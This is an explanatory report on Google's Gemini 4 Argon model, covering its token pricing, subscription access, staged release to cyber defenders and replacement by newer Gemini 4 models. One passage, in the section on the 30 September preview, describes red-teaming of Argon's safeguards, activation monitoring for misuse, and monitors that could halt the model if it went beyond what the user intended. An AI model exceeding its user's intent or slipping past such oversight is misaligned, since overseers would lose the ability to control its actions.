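# Gemini 4 Argon: price, paid-only access and release timeline

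## What is Gemini 4 Argon, and how is access to it sold?

Gemini 4 Argon is a Google AI model that takes in text, images, audio and video and generates text. It is available only to paying customers, who are either subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra, Google's two most expensive consumer plans, or developers who pay for the Gemini API, which lets their programs send requests to Google's models. Google opened Argon to these customers on 13 October 2026, two weeks after a preview for selected cybersecurity partners. Developers at first paid $2 per million tokens (units of text, often parts of words) they sent to the model and $10 per million tokens it generated. These introductory rates doubled on 1 December, and Google Cloud, the company's division for business customers, now lists Argon at $4 and $20.

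### Argon's place among Google's models

Google calls its smaller, cheaper models Flash. Its more capable models were called Pro until this year, and Argon belongs to this higher tier. Google built Argon for complex, long-running tasks in software engineering, finance, legal work and cybersecurity, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). In a long-running task, the model takes many steps before a person looks at the result, and each step uses tokens. For example, it might write a program, run it, find an error and rewrite the code a dozen times.

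The upper class had gone without a new model for some time. In the dated list of API changes that Google (2026) keeps for developers, Gemini 3.1 Pro appears as a preview on 19 February. Google then brought out Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, 3.6 Flash in July, 3.7 Flash in August and 3.8 Flash at the start of September. It unveiled Argon on 30 September, a little over seven months after 3.1 Pro. (Google did publish its Gemma 4 models in April, but those are open models, which anyone can download and run. Argon is proprietary: Google keeps the model and sells the use of it.)

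Google is about to replace Argon with Carbon in the Gemini API. Carbon is one of three newer Gemini 4 models, along with Hydrogen and Neon, that Google opened to developers in November. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of Google's list of changes, has an entry for 1 December that marks Argon as deprecated, meaning that Google is retiring it. From 15 December, Google will send every API request for Argon to Carbon and charge Carbon's rates, which are the same as Argon's. The notice does not mention the Gemini app.

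### The context window

Argon's context window, the maximum amount of text it can consider at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, according to a guide by AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions for chatbots. That is roughly 750,000 English words, or a 1,500-page book.

The window has to hold the user's input, the answer, and the reasoning that the model generates before it answers, which Google Cloud counts as part of the output. If a program sends Argon exactly one million tokens of documents, only 48,576 tokens remain for the reasoning and the answer together. That is fewer than the 65,536 tokens that Argon will generate by default in a single reply, so a very long input can reduce the space for output. Google Cloud allows Gemini 4 replies of up to a million tokens, but a reply of that length would leave almost no room for a long input.

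Developers also pay for the input they put in the window. At the rates in force since December, a request that filled the whole window with input would cost about $4.19, before any charge for output. The window starts empty with each new conversation, so it doesn't work as permanent memory. When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest text drops out.

In the Gemini app, Google's chatbot for phones and the web, the size of the context window depends on the customer's plan. AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens for people without a plan, 128,000 for AI Plus (the cheapest paid plan), and a million for AI Pro and AI Ultra. The two plans that include Argon therefore also provide its full context window.

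### Paying by the month or by the token

The first way to buy access is a subscription. Google opened the model to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in 2026 (*Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*). They can also use it in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, according to Oberoi's *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders* (2026). Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, not a price per token, and get a usage allowance that every chat draws down and that refreshes every five hours. Heavy users pay the same fee as light users but are far more likely to run out and have to wait for the allowance to refresh.

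API billing works more like an electricity meter. A developer's program sends requests to Google's servers and receives the model's output, and Google charges for the tokens that go in each direction. Google limits how fast requests may arrive, but there is no allowance to use up, so the bill grows for as long as the program keeps sending them. A company that builds Argon into a customer service tool pays for every question its customers ask, and those customers may never learn that a Google model produced the answers. The company also pays if a programming mistake sends the same long document ten thousand times. In March 2026 Google added spending caps for individual projects, which developers can use to limit such charges.

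Businesses can also buy Argon by the token through Google Cloud. Prices there can differ from those of the Gemini API, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026), but Argon's standard rates are the same on both.

A subscription and an API account are separate purchases. Puter notes that Google's consumer plans do not include API access, so an AI Ultra subscriber who wants to call Argon from her own program has to pay for those tokens on top of her monthly fee. Paying for API tokens does not give a developer access to Argon in the Gemini app, either. The rates of $2 and $10, and the doubling on 1 December, apply to the API and not to subscriptions.

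### What Google counts in a single request

A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, by Puter's rule of thumb. Google also converts images and other kinds of input into tokens, so a photograph or recording has a token count for billing.

If a small law firm's program sends Argon a 15,000-word contract and asks which clauses let either side end the agreement early, the exchange involves three kinds of token. A fourth kind appears only if the firm asks a second question.

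The contract and the question are the *input tokens*. At three quarters of a word per token, the contract's 15,000 words make about 20,000 tokens. The question adds a couple of dozen, few enough to ignore. At $4 per million tokens, the input costs 8 cents.

Before it answers, Argon generates reasoning in which it might go through the contract clause by clause, compare two definitions and discard a false lead. The tokens in this reasoning are called *thinking tokens*. Suppose there are 3,000 of them, and the answer, a list of clauses with a line of explanation for each, runs to 375 words, or 500 tokens. Google bills both as *output tokens* at $20 per million, so the 3,500 tokens cost 7 cents, 6 for the reasoning and 1 for the answer the lawyer reads.

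The whole request costs 15 cents, twice what it would have cost in November. The split between input and output costs will vary a great deal from one request to the next because of thinking tokens. A short reply to a hard question can use thousands of them, as Puter points out, and they are difficult to predict. Google offers developers a function that counts the tokens in a request before they send it, but according to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, it covers only the input. The output count arrives with the response. The law firm can therefore know in advance that its contract will cost 8 cents to send, but it can only guess at the other 7 cents. Developers can reduce the number of thinking tokens by setting a lower thinking level for simple jobs.

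Argon and Carbon have the same per-token rates. But in its notice about the switch from Argon to Carbon, Google warned that developers could spend more on output because Carbon may use more thinking tokens on complex tasks.

Now the lawyer asks a follow-up question about the same contract. The program sends all 20,000 tokens again because the model needs the text to answer. But Google's servers have already processed this text, and if they still hold the result, they can reuse it. Tokens reused this way are *cached input*, which Google bills at 20 cents per million for Argon, a twentieth of the normal input price. This cuts the contract's share of the second bill from 8 cents to less than half a cent. With Argon the saving is automatic, according to Puter. On some other Gemini models, developers can also set up a cache themselves for an hourly storage fee.

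### Why output costs more than input

Argon's output costs five times as much per token as its input, as it did before the December increase. Most companies that sell models by the token charge more for output. The usual technical explanation is that a model can process the tokens of a prompt largely in parallel but has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Each new token therefore requires another pass through the whole model, and in every pass the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set by training) from memory. One round of fetching can process thousands of prompt tokens, but it produces only one token of an answer for each customer. Providers reduce this difference by handling many customers' requests together, but they do not remove it.

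This explains why output costs more than input, but not exactly how much more. By Puter's figures, output cost six times as much as input on Gemini 3.1 Pro for prompts of ordinary length, a little over eight times as much on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and four times as much on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If computing costs alone set the ratio, it would probably vary less between one company's models. Google presumably also considers what rivals charge and what sort of use it wants to encourage.

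A customer's bill depends on the ratio of input to output tokens as well as the total. The law firm sent nearly six times as many tokens as it got back and still paid almost as much for the output as for the input. A customer who had Argon write long documents from short instructions would pay the higher output rate for nearly all the tokens.

### Two things called free

People who write that Argon has "no free tier" can mean either of two things, and they affect different groups.

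The free plan of the Gemini app does not include Argon. Users without a subscription can chat with some of Google's other models, with a smaller context window and a usage limit.

The other is the free tier of the Gemini API, which is for developers. Google describes it in its price list as limited access to certain models, with free input and output tokens. It suits someone who is testing an idea or running a small tool. Google uses content from the free tier, but not the paid tier, to improve its products, so a law firm would have good reason to keep its clients' contracts out of it. The free models come mostly from the Flash family. Argon has never been one of them, and Puter lists it as available on the paid tier only.

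Argon is therefore paid-only in both senses, but this is not a general rule, because Google decides on each kind of free access separately. For instance, when it released Gemini 4 Hydrogen to developers on 12 November, it put the model on the free API tier immediately. Developers could then send Hydrogen requests without paying, but the announcement did not determine what free-plan users would get in the app.

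Only vetted cybersecurity defenders could join the preview of Gemini 4 Argon, but since the general release customers have not needed Google's approval to buy access. The page title of Google's release announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), called the model "available for everyone", which was fair compared with the preview but could be confusing because access was still paid. Consumers also needed a qualifying subscription, and the announcement named AI Pro and AI Ultra but left out AI Plus.

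## How did Argon move from a restricted preview to general release?

Google gave vetted cybersecurity defenders access to Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened the model to paying customers thirteen days later, on 13 October. By then Google had missed its own target for a new flagship by more than three months. A newer model, Neon, replaced Argon in the Gemini app on 18 November, about five weeks after the general release.

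### The missed date in June

Journalists who covered the launch counted the wait from Gemini 3. Kanchwala wrote in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had released no new flagship since that series came out in November 2025. That gap is more than ten months, compared with seven since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Google had led people to expect a new model sooner. In May, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the next major model would come out in June. Most observers took him to mean Gemini 3.5 Pro, but Mills recalls that Google never released a model of that name. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic released new flagship models.

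It is less clear why Google missed the June date. Axios, the news site Mills writes for, reported in July that poor morale at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, was part of the reason. Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters story that described "months of delays and a leadership shakeup" at the lab, and Kanchwala also mentions the shakeup. Neither account establishes that the shakeup caused the delay. Mills suggests that critics might judge the delay less harshly because of the debate over AI safety, since OpenAI had just scrapped one of its own models over security issues. This doesn't show that Google missed June for safety reasons.

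On the day of the unveiling, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg that this was inaccurate.

### 30 September: cyber defenders first

At first, only members of Google's Fairwind Program for cybersecurity defenders could use Argon outside the company, according to Riley (2026) in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google had opened the program on 3 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. By the end of the month, more than 650 organizations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Mills describes the group that received Argon as small, so 650 is best read as an upper limit on the number of organizations that had access at first. Thousands of Google employees were already using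 the model.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote in his announcement that access was restricted because releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". Google was taking part in a voluntary US government process in which developers give officials access to a model before its release. It was also still strengthening its safeguards against the use of Argon for cyberattacks or weapons development. Kanchwala writes that Google planned to refine those safeguards using feedback from the early group before a public launch.

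Google monitored Argon's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer, for signs of misuse. Teams inside and outside the company tried to break the safeguards. Separate monitors followed Argon's reasoning and actions and could stop the model if it went beyond what the user intended.

Argon's abilities also help explain why Google chose cyber defenders for the initial group. Google says the model can find, validate and patch critical software flaws on its own. An attacker could use the same skill to find flaws without patching them. Google therefore gave Fairwind members a version without the cyber guardrails, which restrict what the model will do in cybersecurity, so that they could use its full ability for defense. The security firm Wiz used Argon to find a critical vulnerability in healthcare software used by hospitals around the world. The flaw exposed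 personal data, and Google says earlier frontier models had missed it.

Google presumably wanted defenders to find such flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. But a thirteen-day lead would be of limited help, because organizations often need longer than that to fix a flaw and install the fix everywhere, and attackers could already use other companies' models.

Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date. Kanchwala reported that paid API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would come first. Mills said less specifically that Google would expand access after additional testing, starting with paying subscribers. If Kanchwala's account was right, AI Pro subscribers, who pay less, could expect to wait longer than Ultra subscribers.

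### 13 October: AI Pro joins the first wave

On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers through the paid API, to businesses, and to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers at the same time. In the US, AI Pro costs $19.99 a month and Ultra starts at $99.99 (Riley, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers*). Including Pro lowered the price of the cheapest consumer subscription with access to Argon from about $100 a month to about $20.

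13 October was the date of the announcement and the start of Pro access, but some Pro subscribers didn't get the model in the app until later. Google wrote on its plans page that Argon was still rolling out to Pro.

Ultra subscribers still kept some of the priority that Google had first promised. They had higher usage limits for Argon, and Reuters reported that only they could use it in Antigravity, Google's tool for having AI agents write software. Google's reasons for moving Pro forward are unclear. Its tests may have gone well, or it may have had more computing capacity than it expected. It also had a commercial reason to offer its new flagship to more customers after such a long delay.

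The restricted program continued alongside the general release. Ordinary customers got Argon with its cyber guardrails, and security teams that wanted the version without them still had to apply to Fairwind. Google announced the same day that it was expanding the program to hundreds more partners.

### Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon

On 28 October, fifteen days after Argon went on general sale, Google announced Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes as the company's strongest model, particularly in cybersecurity and long tasks. As with Argon, a small group of cyber defenders got it first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a score of 59 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. That was nine points more than Argon (Artificial Analysis, 2026, *Gemini 4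 Carbon is the new #1*).

This changed little for most customers at first, because they couldn't buy Carbon. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, advised buyers to plan on Argon and treat the newer model as a later upgrade.

That upgrade came on 10 November, when Google opened Carbon to paying developers, businesses and AI Ultra subscribers. Argon had been the best Google model on general sale for exactly four weeks. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026), Google still recommended Argon for most coding and knowledge work. Carbon uses its extra tokens to explore a problem and check its own work, which suits it to jobs such as tracing a bug through several parts of an app. Argon remained the best model available to AI Pro subscribers, who did not get Carbon.

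Two days later, on 12 November, Google released a lower-tier model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, without a restricted preview. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it Google's "daily driver for agentic workflows", meaning everyday jobs in which a model takes a series of actions. Rojas (2026) explained in *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* that Google placed Hydrogen below Argon and Carbon, which it reserved for deep reasoning over long tasks. Even people on the app's free plan could get Hydrogen, though the app decided from each prompt whether to use it.

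Hydrogen scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index at its default thinking level and 54 at its highest, against 50 for Argon. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes these figures to Google and cautions against taking one index as proof that Hydrogen is better at everything. The one-point gap at the default level is too small to rank the two models, but it suggests that, on this measure, Google's everyday model had caught up with the flagship Google had unveiled six weeks earlier.

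Google released Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and it scored one point higher than Carbon on the index. Developers could use it through the API on the first day. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got it in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, so Pro subscribers now had a Google model that outscored Argon by a wide margin.

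### How Argon lost its place

Neon fully replaced Argon in the Gemini app, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*. Fischer (2026), in *Google lança Gemini 4 Neon para substituir Argon; veja o que muda*, reported from Brazil that Neon was replacing both Argon and the older Pro model for subscribers. Argon was therefore available in the app for about five weeks, from 13 October to 18 November, though both rollouts took time to reach everyone. An AI Pro subscription no longer gives access to Argon in the app.

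In the API, by contrast, a developer's program names the model in each request, so a new release does not by itself change which model an existing program uses. Programs that requested Argon on 17 November still got Argon on 19 November. Under Google's deprecation notice of 1 December, this arrangement ends on 15 December.

Argon has two successors, Neon in the app and Carbon in the API. Its API run will have lasted nine weeks. Google gave notice of the API switch just three weeks after recommending Argon for most coding and knowledge work. A company that tested a product on Argon in October has only two weeks from the notice to check that the product still works properly on Carbon, or to choose another model. The switch will happen without any change to the company's program, so a company that misses the notice may find out only when its results or bills change.

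### Two releases on the same schedule

Google released Argon and Carbon on nearly the same timetable. It announced each model on a Wednesday, gave it to cyber defenders, and opened it to paying customers thirteen days later, on a Tuesday. Both times, Google promised wider access "as soon as possible" without giving a date.

The stated reasons also matched. Google called its approach to Carbon deliberate, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the company's monthly roundup. The US government and some of the Fairwind defenders were testing Carbon while Google refined its guardrails for a broader launch.

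Google released Carbon more cautiously than Argon in two ways. It started with only a subset of the defenders and planned to widen access gradually within Fairwind. When it opened Carbon to consumers, it included Ultra subscribers but not Pro, with no timeline for cheaper plans. Carbon's release thus followed the order that Google had first promised for Argon.

The matching intervals suggest that Google had settled on a preview of about two weeks, perhaps to fit the government's testing, though this is an inference from two cases and Google did not announce a fixed period. The preview also had commercial uses. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 about a week before Google unveiled Argon, and an early announcement let Google publish favorable comparisons before it was ready to serve millions of users. Opening a model in steps also spreads the load on a company's chips. These commercial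 considerations are compatible with the safety reasons Google gave, and they probably played some part.

Google released Neon to paying customers at once, although it scored slightly higher than Carbon, which had a restricted preview. This complicates the safety explanation, because Neon should also have had a preview if general capability decided which models Google held back. Google may have given more weight to cyber skills than to overall scores. It promoted Carbon for its cybersecurity performance, while *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) emphasized complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. Alternatively, the safeguards Google had built for Argon and Carbon may have been ready for Neon. Either explanation would be consistent with a phased approach based on risk, but which is right cannot be determined from the index scores.

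### Why some reports are a day off

Several reports from Asia date these events a day later than American ones because of the time difference. Google's posts are all time-stamped between 16:00 and 21:00 UTC, which is daytime in the US but after midnight in Japan.

| Event | Google's post (UTC) | US date | Date in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon unveiled | 30 September, 20:00 | 30 September | 1 October |
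| Argon's general release | 13 October, 16:00 | 13 October | 14 October |
| Carbon unveiled | 28 October, 17:00 | 28 October | 29 October |
| Carbon opened to paying customers | 10 November, 16:00 | 10 November | 11 November |
| Hydrogen released | 12 November, 18:00 | 12 November | 13 November |
| Neon released | 18 November, 21:00 | 18 November | 19 November |

ケータイ Watch's *Google「Gemini 4 Argon」の提供スタート、APIや企業向けに加えAI Ultra/Proユーザーも利用可能に* (2026) dates Argon's general release to 14 October, which is correct in Japan time. HelenTech's *Google、先行公開していた「Gemini 4 Carbon」を開発者や AI Ultra ユーザー向けにも提供開始* gives 11 November for Carbon, which is also correct in Japan time, but it labels the date as local time at the source, where it was still 10 November.

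In the passage that Slashdot quotes, Reuters dates Argon's release to "Wednesday", but 13 October was a Tuesday. Slashdot posted the Reuters story that same afternoon, so the weekday is a mistake, not a time-zone difference.

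## Who can use Argon, and in which products?

At Argon's general release on 13 October 2026, AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app and AI Mode, and developers and businesses could buy it by the token. Free users and AI Plus subscribers could not use it in any Google product. Google has since moved its subscribers to newer models, so Argon is now mainly for developers and businesses.

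### Access on 13 October

The table shows what each group's plan or payment included on that day. AI Studio is Google's website for trying models and starting to build with the API. "Unconfirmed" means there is no clear evidence either way.

| Group | Gemini app | AI Mode in Search | Antigravity | AI Studio | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Plus | No | No | No | No | No |
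| AI Pro | Yes, still rolling out | Yes | No | Unconfirmed | No |
| AI Ultra | Yes, with higher limits | Yes, with higher limits | Yes | Probably | No |
| Paying API developers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprises | Yes, in a business version | No | Unconfirmed | Yes, if they pay for the API | Yes |
| Fairwind members | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Fairwind members had a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails, but it is unclear which product they used to access it. They could also buy the ordinary version, like everyone else.

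The AI Studio entries for subscribers are also uncertain. Around the time of the launch, Google listed access to Argon in AI Studio in a feature-by-feature comparison of its plans, so at least the top plan probably had it. But in its written descriptions of AI Pro and AI Ultra, Google mentioned only an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in connection with AI Studio. Any developer can start using AI Studio for free, but Google reserves its most advanced models for those who upgrade to paid use.

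Access also depended on where a subscriber lived. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that Pro and Ultra subscribers globally could choose Argon in AI Mode, but Google's plans page offered them the model only "in select countries". Google sells both plans in more than 150 countries, so the two descriptions may cover nearly the same places.

Google's consumer plans require a personal account, and their Gemini features are only for adults. People with work accounts need their employer to add Gemini to its subscription. ケータイ Watch reports that companies can get Argon through the API or through Gemini for Business, a version of the assistant for teams.

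Google told subscribers that Argon's answers in the app would be more direct, with less hedging, and that the model would report its progress more often during long jobs. Riley describes a tasks mode that Google introduced on the same day, in which Gemini keeps working after the user has left the computer. It can use more than 40 connected apps, for example to order groceries or book a restaurant table. Google limited this mode to certain countries.

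### What changed by December

Two days later, Google began to offer Argon to AI Pro subscribers in Antigravity. After Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app on 18 November, Google rewrote its plans page and left Argon out. The page now lists Hydrogen for AI Plus subscribers, Neon for AI Pro, and both Carbon and Neon for AI Ultra. Google lists the same models for Antigravity and AI Studio.

Google's overview of Gemini subscriptions could also mislead buyers, because it still advertises Argon as part of AI Pro and AI Ultra. The page lists Carbon but not Hydrogen or Neon, so Google appears to have last updated it between 10 and 12 November. Someone who subscribed to AI Pro today would probably find Neon in the app instead. Neon is the stronger model, so this matters mainly to buyers who want Argon in particular.

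Google's newer plans page doesn't make clear what AI Pro subscribers now get in AI Mode. The page's questions and answers list Carbon in AI Mode as a benefit of AI Pro, but another passage describes Carbon as available to Ultra subscribers. Neither passage mentions Argon.

Developers can still request Argon through the API until 15 December, when Google will redirect their requests to Carbon.

### What the subscriptions cost

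In the US, Google charges $4.99 a month for AI Plus and $19.99 for AI Pro. AI Ultra has two versions, at $99.99 and $199.99, which differ mainly in how much use they allow. The cheapest consumer access to Argon, through AI Pro, cost about $240 a year, four times as much as AI Plus.

AI Pro subscribers can share their plan with up to five other people, and Google says that family members get the AI benefits at no extra cost. If all six used it, the plan would cost $3.33 per person per month. Google doesn't say on that page whether each member gets a separate usage allowance or all six share one, which would matter considerably for a model as demanding as Argon.

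The plans include more than a chatbot. AI Pro, for example, comes with five terabytes of storage and, in some countries, a version of YouTube with fewer ads, so it isn't possible to say how much of the $19.99 paid for Argon. Google's US prices show no change when Argon arrived in the app or when Neon replaced it.

Google now offers students a free year of AI Plus in some countries, but AI Plus never included Argon. Google also offers them AI Pro bundled with YouTube Premium at a discount of up to 70%.

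AI Pro subscribers also get $10 a month in Google Cloud credit, and AI Ultra subscribers get $40 or $100, depending on the size of their plan. Google Cloud sells Argon by the token, so this credit might pay for modest use outside the app. Google does not state on its plans page that the credit can be spent on Gemini models, so subscribers may want to check before counting on it.

Google charges businesses from $21 per person per month for the Business edition of Gemini Enterprise, which allows up to 300 seats and can be set up without an IT department. The Standard and Plus editions start at $30 and add the security controls that larger organizations need. Google does not name the models that these editions include, so a subscription does not guarantee access to a particular model.

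### How the usage limits work

Until May 2026, Google limited subscribers by the number of prompts they could send. An older Google help page gives the daily maximums for Gemini 3.1 Pro, then the most capable model in the app: 30 prompts with AI Plus, 100 with AI Pro and 500 with AI Ultra. Long prompts or large files could reduce these numbers, but subscribers had a rough idea of what they were buying.

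On 17 May, Google switched adult users to limits based on computing. Each request now uses part of an allowance, depending on how complex the prompt is, which features the user turns on and how long the conversation has become. A one-line question uses more at the end of a long conversation about a 200-page document than in a new chat, presumably because the model has to take the earlier text into account again. Google warns that its Pro model, extended thinking, Deep Research (a feature that reads many websites and writes a report) and the generation of images, video or music use up the allowance faster.

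The allowance refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a separate weekly limit. Google has not published the ratio between the two limits, but suppose the weekly limit equals ten full five-hour allowances. A subscriber who used every allowance in full would reach it after about two days. Someone who used a quarter of each of the week's nearly 34 allowances would never reach it. The weekly limit therefore matters most to people who run Gemini around the clock on the kind of long jobs Google built Argon for.

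Google describes each plan's allowance as a multiple of another plan's. AI Plus has twice the standard allowance of the free plan, and AI Pro has four times the standard allowance. The two sizes of AI Ultra have five times and 20 times the AI Pro allowance. Multiplying these figures gives a price for each unit of use, where one unit is the allowance of a person without a plan:

| Plan | US price per month | Allowance, in units | Price per unit |
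|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | $0 | 1 | $0 |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | 2 | $2.50 |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, smaller | $99.99 | 20 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, larger | $199.99 | 80 | $2.50 |

The smaller Ultra plan costs five times as much as AI Pro and allows five times the use, so the price per unit of use is the same. The larger Ultra plan costs twice as much as the smaller one and allows four times the use, which halves the price per unit. For a subscriber who only wants to use Argon more in the app, the larger plan is much better value if she needs that much use. AI Plus costs the same per unit as the larger Ultra plan, but its subscribers use their allowance on less capable models.

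These figures depend on Google's baseline, which was not always consistent. Around the launch, Google's plans page advertised "up to 20x access" with AI Ultra. In a footnote, the baseline was access without an AI subscription, but further down the page it was AI Pro, which would mean four times as much use. The table compares Ultra with AI Pro because Google's help page and newer plans page both do.

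### What the allowance meant for Argon

Google does not say how many prompts, tokens or hours of Argon any plan includes. It promised AI Pro subscribers "expanded access" and AI Ultra subscribers "higher access". Subscribers can tell from this which plan offers more, but not how much work they can do in a week. The old figure of 100 prompts a day can't be used to estimate Argon's limits, because it applied to a different model and Google has not explained how to convert prompts into computing.

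Subscribers also couldn't tell from the multiples how fast Argon used the allowance. Google wrote its notice about the new limits almost five months before Argon reached subscribers, and named only the Pro model of the time. Argon was a larger step up from the Flash models and often generated a lot of reasoning before answering, so it very likely used the allowance faster than they did. If so, a subscriber who sent every small question to Argon would have run out sooner than one who kept it for difficult work.

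Subscribers who reach their usage limit may not have to stop. When Google announced the new system, it said it would automatically switch them to smaller, faster models, Webster reported for AndroidGuys. Under that plan, a long session could start with Argon and end with a weaker model. This is convenient for casual chat, but it could cause trouble during a complicated analysis if the user didn't notice the switch. Webster also wrote that Google planned to sell extra credits to Pro and Ultra subscribers. Google now offers such credits for the Gemini app, so heavy users can pay for more use without moving to a more expensive plan.

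All these multiples apply to the Gemini app. Antigravity has its own rate limits, and Google doesn't publish multiples for them. It calls them "entry" limits for AI Pro, "higher" for the smaller Ultra plan and "highest" for the larger one.

### Argon in Antigravity

Anyone can start using Antigravity without paying, within basic weekly limits, but the choice of models depends on the user's plan.

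At launch, Google limited Argon in Antigravity to AI Ultra subscribers. Guyot (2026), in *Google ouvre Gemini 4 Argon à ses abonnés AI Pro*, reported on 14 October that AI Pro subscribers would get the model in the app and in AI Mode but not in Antigravity. Google's plans page also listed Argon in Antigravity as a benefit of Ultra only. AI Pro subscribers could still use Antigravity with other models.

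They could also write software with Argon inside the Gemini app, where Google advertised "agentic coding" as one of Argon's features for both plans. On the same day, Google built Antigravity into the Gemini app for Mac computers (Li, 2026, *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*). A user could discuss an idea in a chat, then turn the chat into a coding session without opening another program. Google did not mention a Windows version, so AI Pro subscribers with Windows computers had less to make up for the restriction.

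The restriction lasted two days. On 15 October Google began offering Argon in Antigravity to AI Pro subscribers too, according to Schoon (2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*). Batista (2026, *Gemini 4 Argon chega ao Pro e Ultra no app*) confirmed from Brazil on 26 October that both plans included it. Articles from the first two days that describe Argon in Antigravity as exclusive to Ultra were correct at the time, but buyers who relied on them later in October would have paid $80 a month more than necessary for it.

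Google's reason for the brief delay is not known. Coding agents can work for hours and generate far more text than a person chatting, so Google may have wanted to see how much computing Ultra subscribers used before admitting more people. On 13 October, Li (2026) described Antigravity in *Gemini app rolling out Gemini 4 Argon to AI Pro* as one of several places where the rollout was only starting, which fits this explanation.

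Google did not repeat the restriction with Neon, which AI Pro subscribers could use in Antigravity, including the command-line version, from the day the model launched. But Google still lists Carbon in Antigravity for AI Ultra subscribers only.

Subscribers on a free trial or similar offer may not get Argon in Antigravity. In a post reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, Google offers Neon to "all" Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app but to "paid" ones in Antigravity, which suggests that this restriction applies to Neon. It is unclear whether Google applied it to Argon in October.

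### Six free months for scientists

Riley reports that with the general release, Google also offered up to 10,000 scientists who apply six months of free access to Antigravity at its highest limits. This was the main exception to the rule that ordinary users had to pay for Argon.

The highest limits in Antigravity normally come with the larger Ultra plan, which costs $1,200 for six months. If Google filled all 10,000 places, the offer would be worth up to $12 million at US list prices. That is a maximum because an Ultra subscription also includes storage, higher limits in the Gemini app and other benefits that Google did not promise the scientists. The cost to Google would depend on how much the scientists used Antigravity.

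Scientists have to apply for free access and the number of places is limited, so a research job alone is not enough. Google does not appear to have published detailed rules on who counts as a scientist, so it is unclear whether a doctoral student or a researcher at a private company would qualify. It is also unclear how Google would choose if more than 10,000 people applied.

The offer covers a level of use in Antigravity, not Argon specifically. A scientist who started in mid-October would have access until mid-April 2027, long after Google had changed Antigravity's listed models to Neon and Carbon. The offer also doesn't cover the API, so a laboratory that wanted its own program to send thousands of measurements to Argon would still have to pay for the tokens.

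### The Fairwind Program after the general release

Still, only members of the Fairwind Program can use Argon without its cyber guardrails. Even the most expensive Ultra plan and large API accounts come with the guarded version.

Google vets the cybersecurity teams that apply, but it does not seem to have published detailed criteria, such as a minimum size or a required certificate. The program has hundreds of member organizations, so it is evidently not limited to a few famous ones. A small company's security team could reasonably apply, though it cannot judge its chances beforehand. A team that Google turns down can still buy the ordinary version of Argon and use it for any work the guardrails allow.

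## What does it cost to use Argon through the API?

Argon costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice what Google charged until 30 November 2026. Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, so the bill for a long job depends heavily on how much text the model reads more than once. An agent that reads the same 100,000 tokens in each of 20 calls might cost $9.36 without caching and $2.14 with it.

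### The price list

The table gives prices in US dollars per million tokens. Each cell shows the introductory price first and then the standard price, which has applied since 1 December. The first three rows are service tiers, which differ in how quickly Google processes a request. Google calls the ordinary tier "Standard", but that name is unrelated to the standard price. The last row is a regional option on Google Cloud.

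| Service | Input | Output, including thinking tokens | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tier | $2, then $4 | $10, then $20 | $0.10, then $0.20 |
| Batch and flex tiers | $1, then $2 | $5, then $10 | $0.05, then $0.10 |
| Priority tier | $3.60, then $7.20 | $18, then $36 | $0.18, then $0.36 |
| Ordinary tier, non-global endpoint | $2.20, then $4.40 | $11, then $22 | $0.11, then $0.22 |

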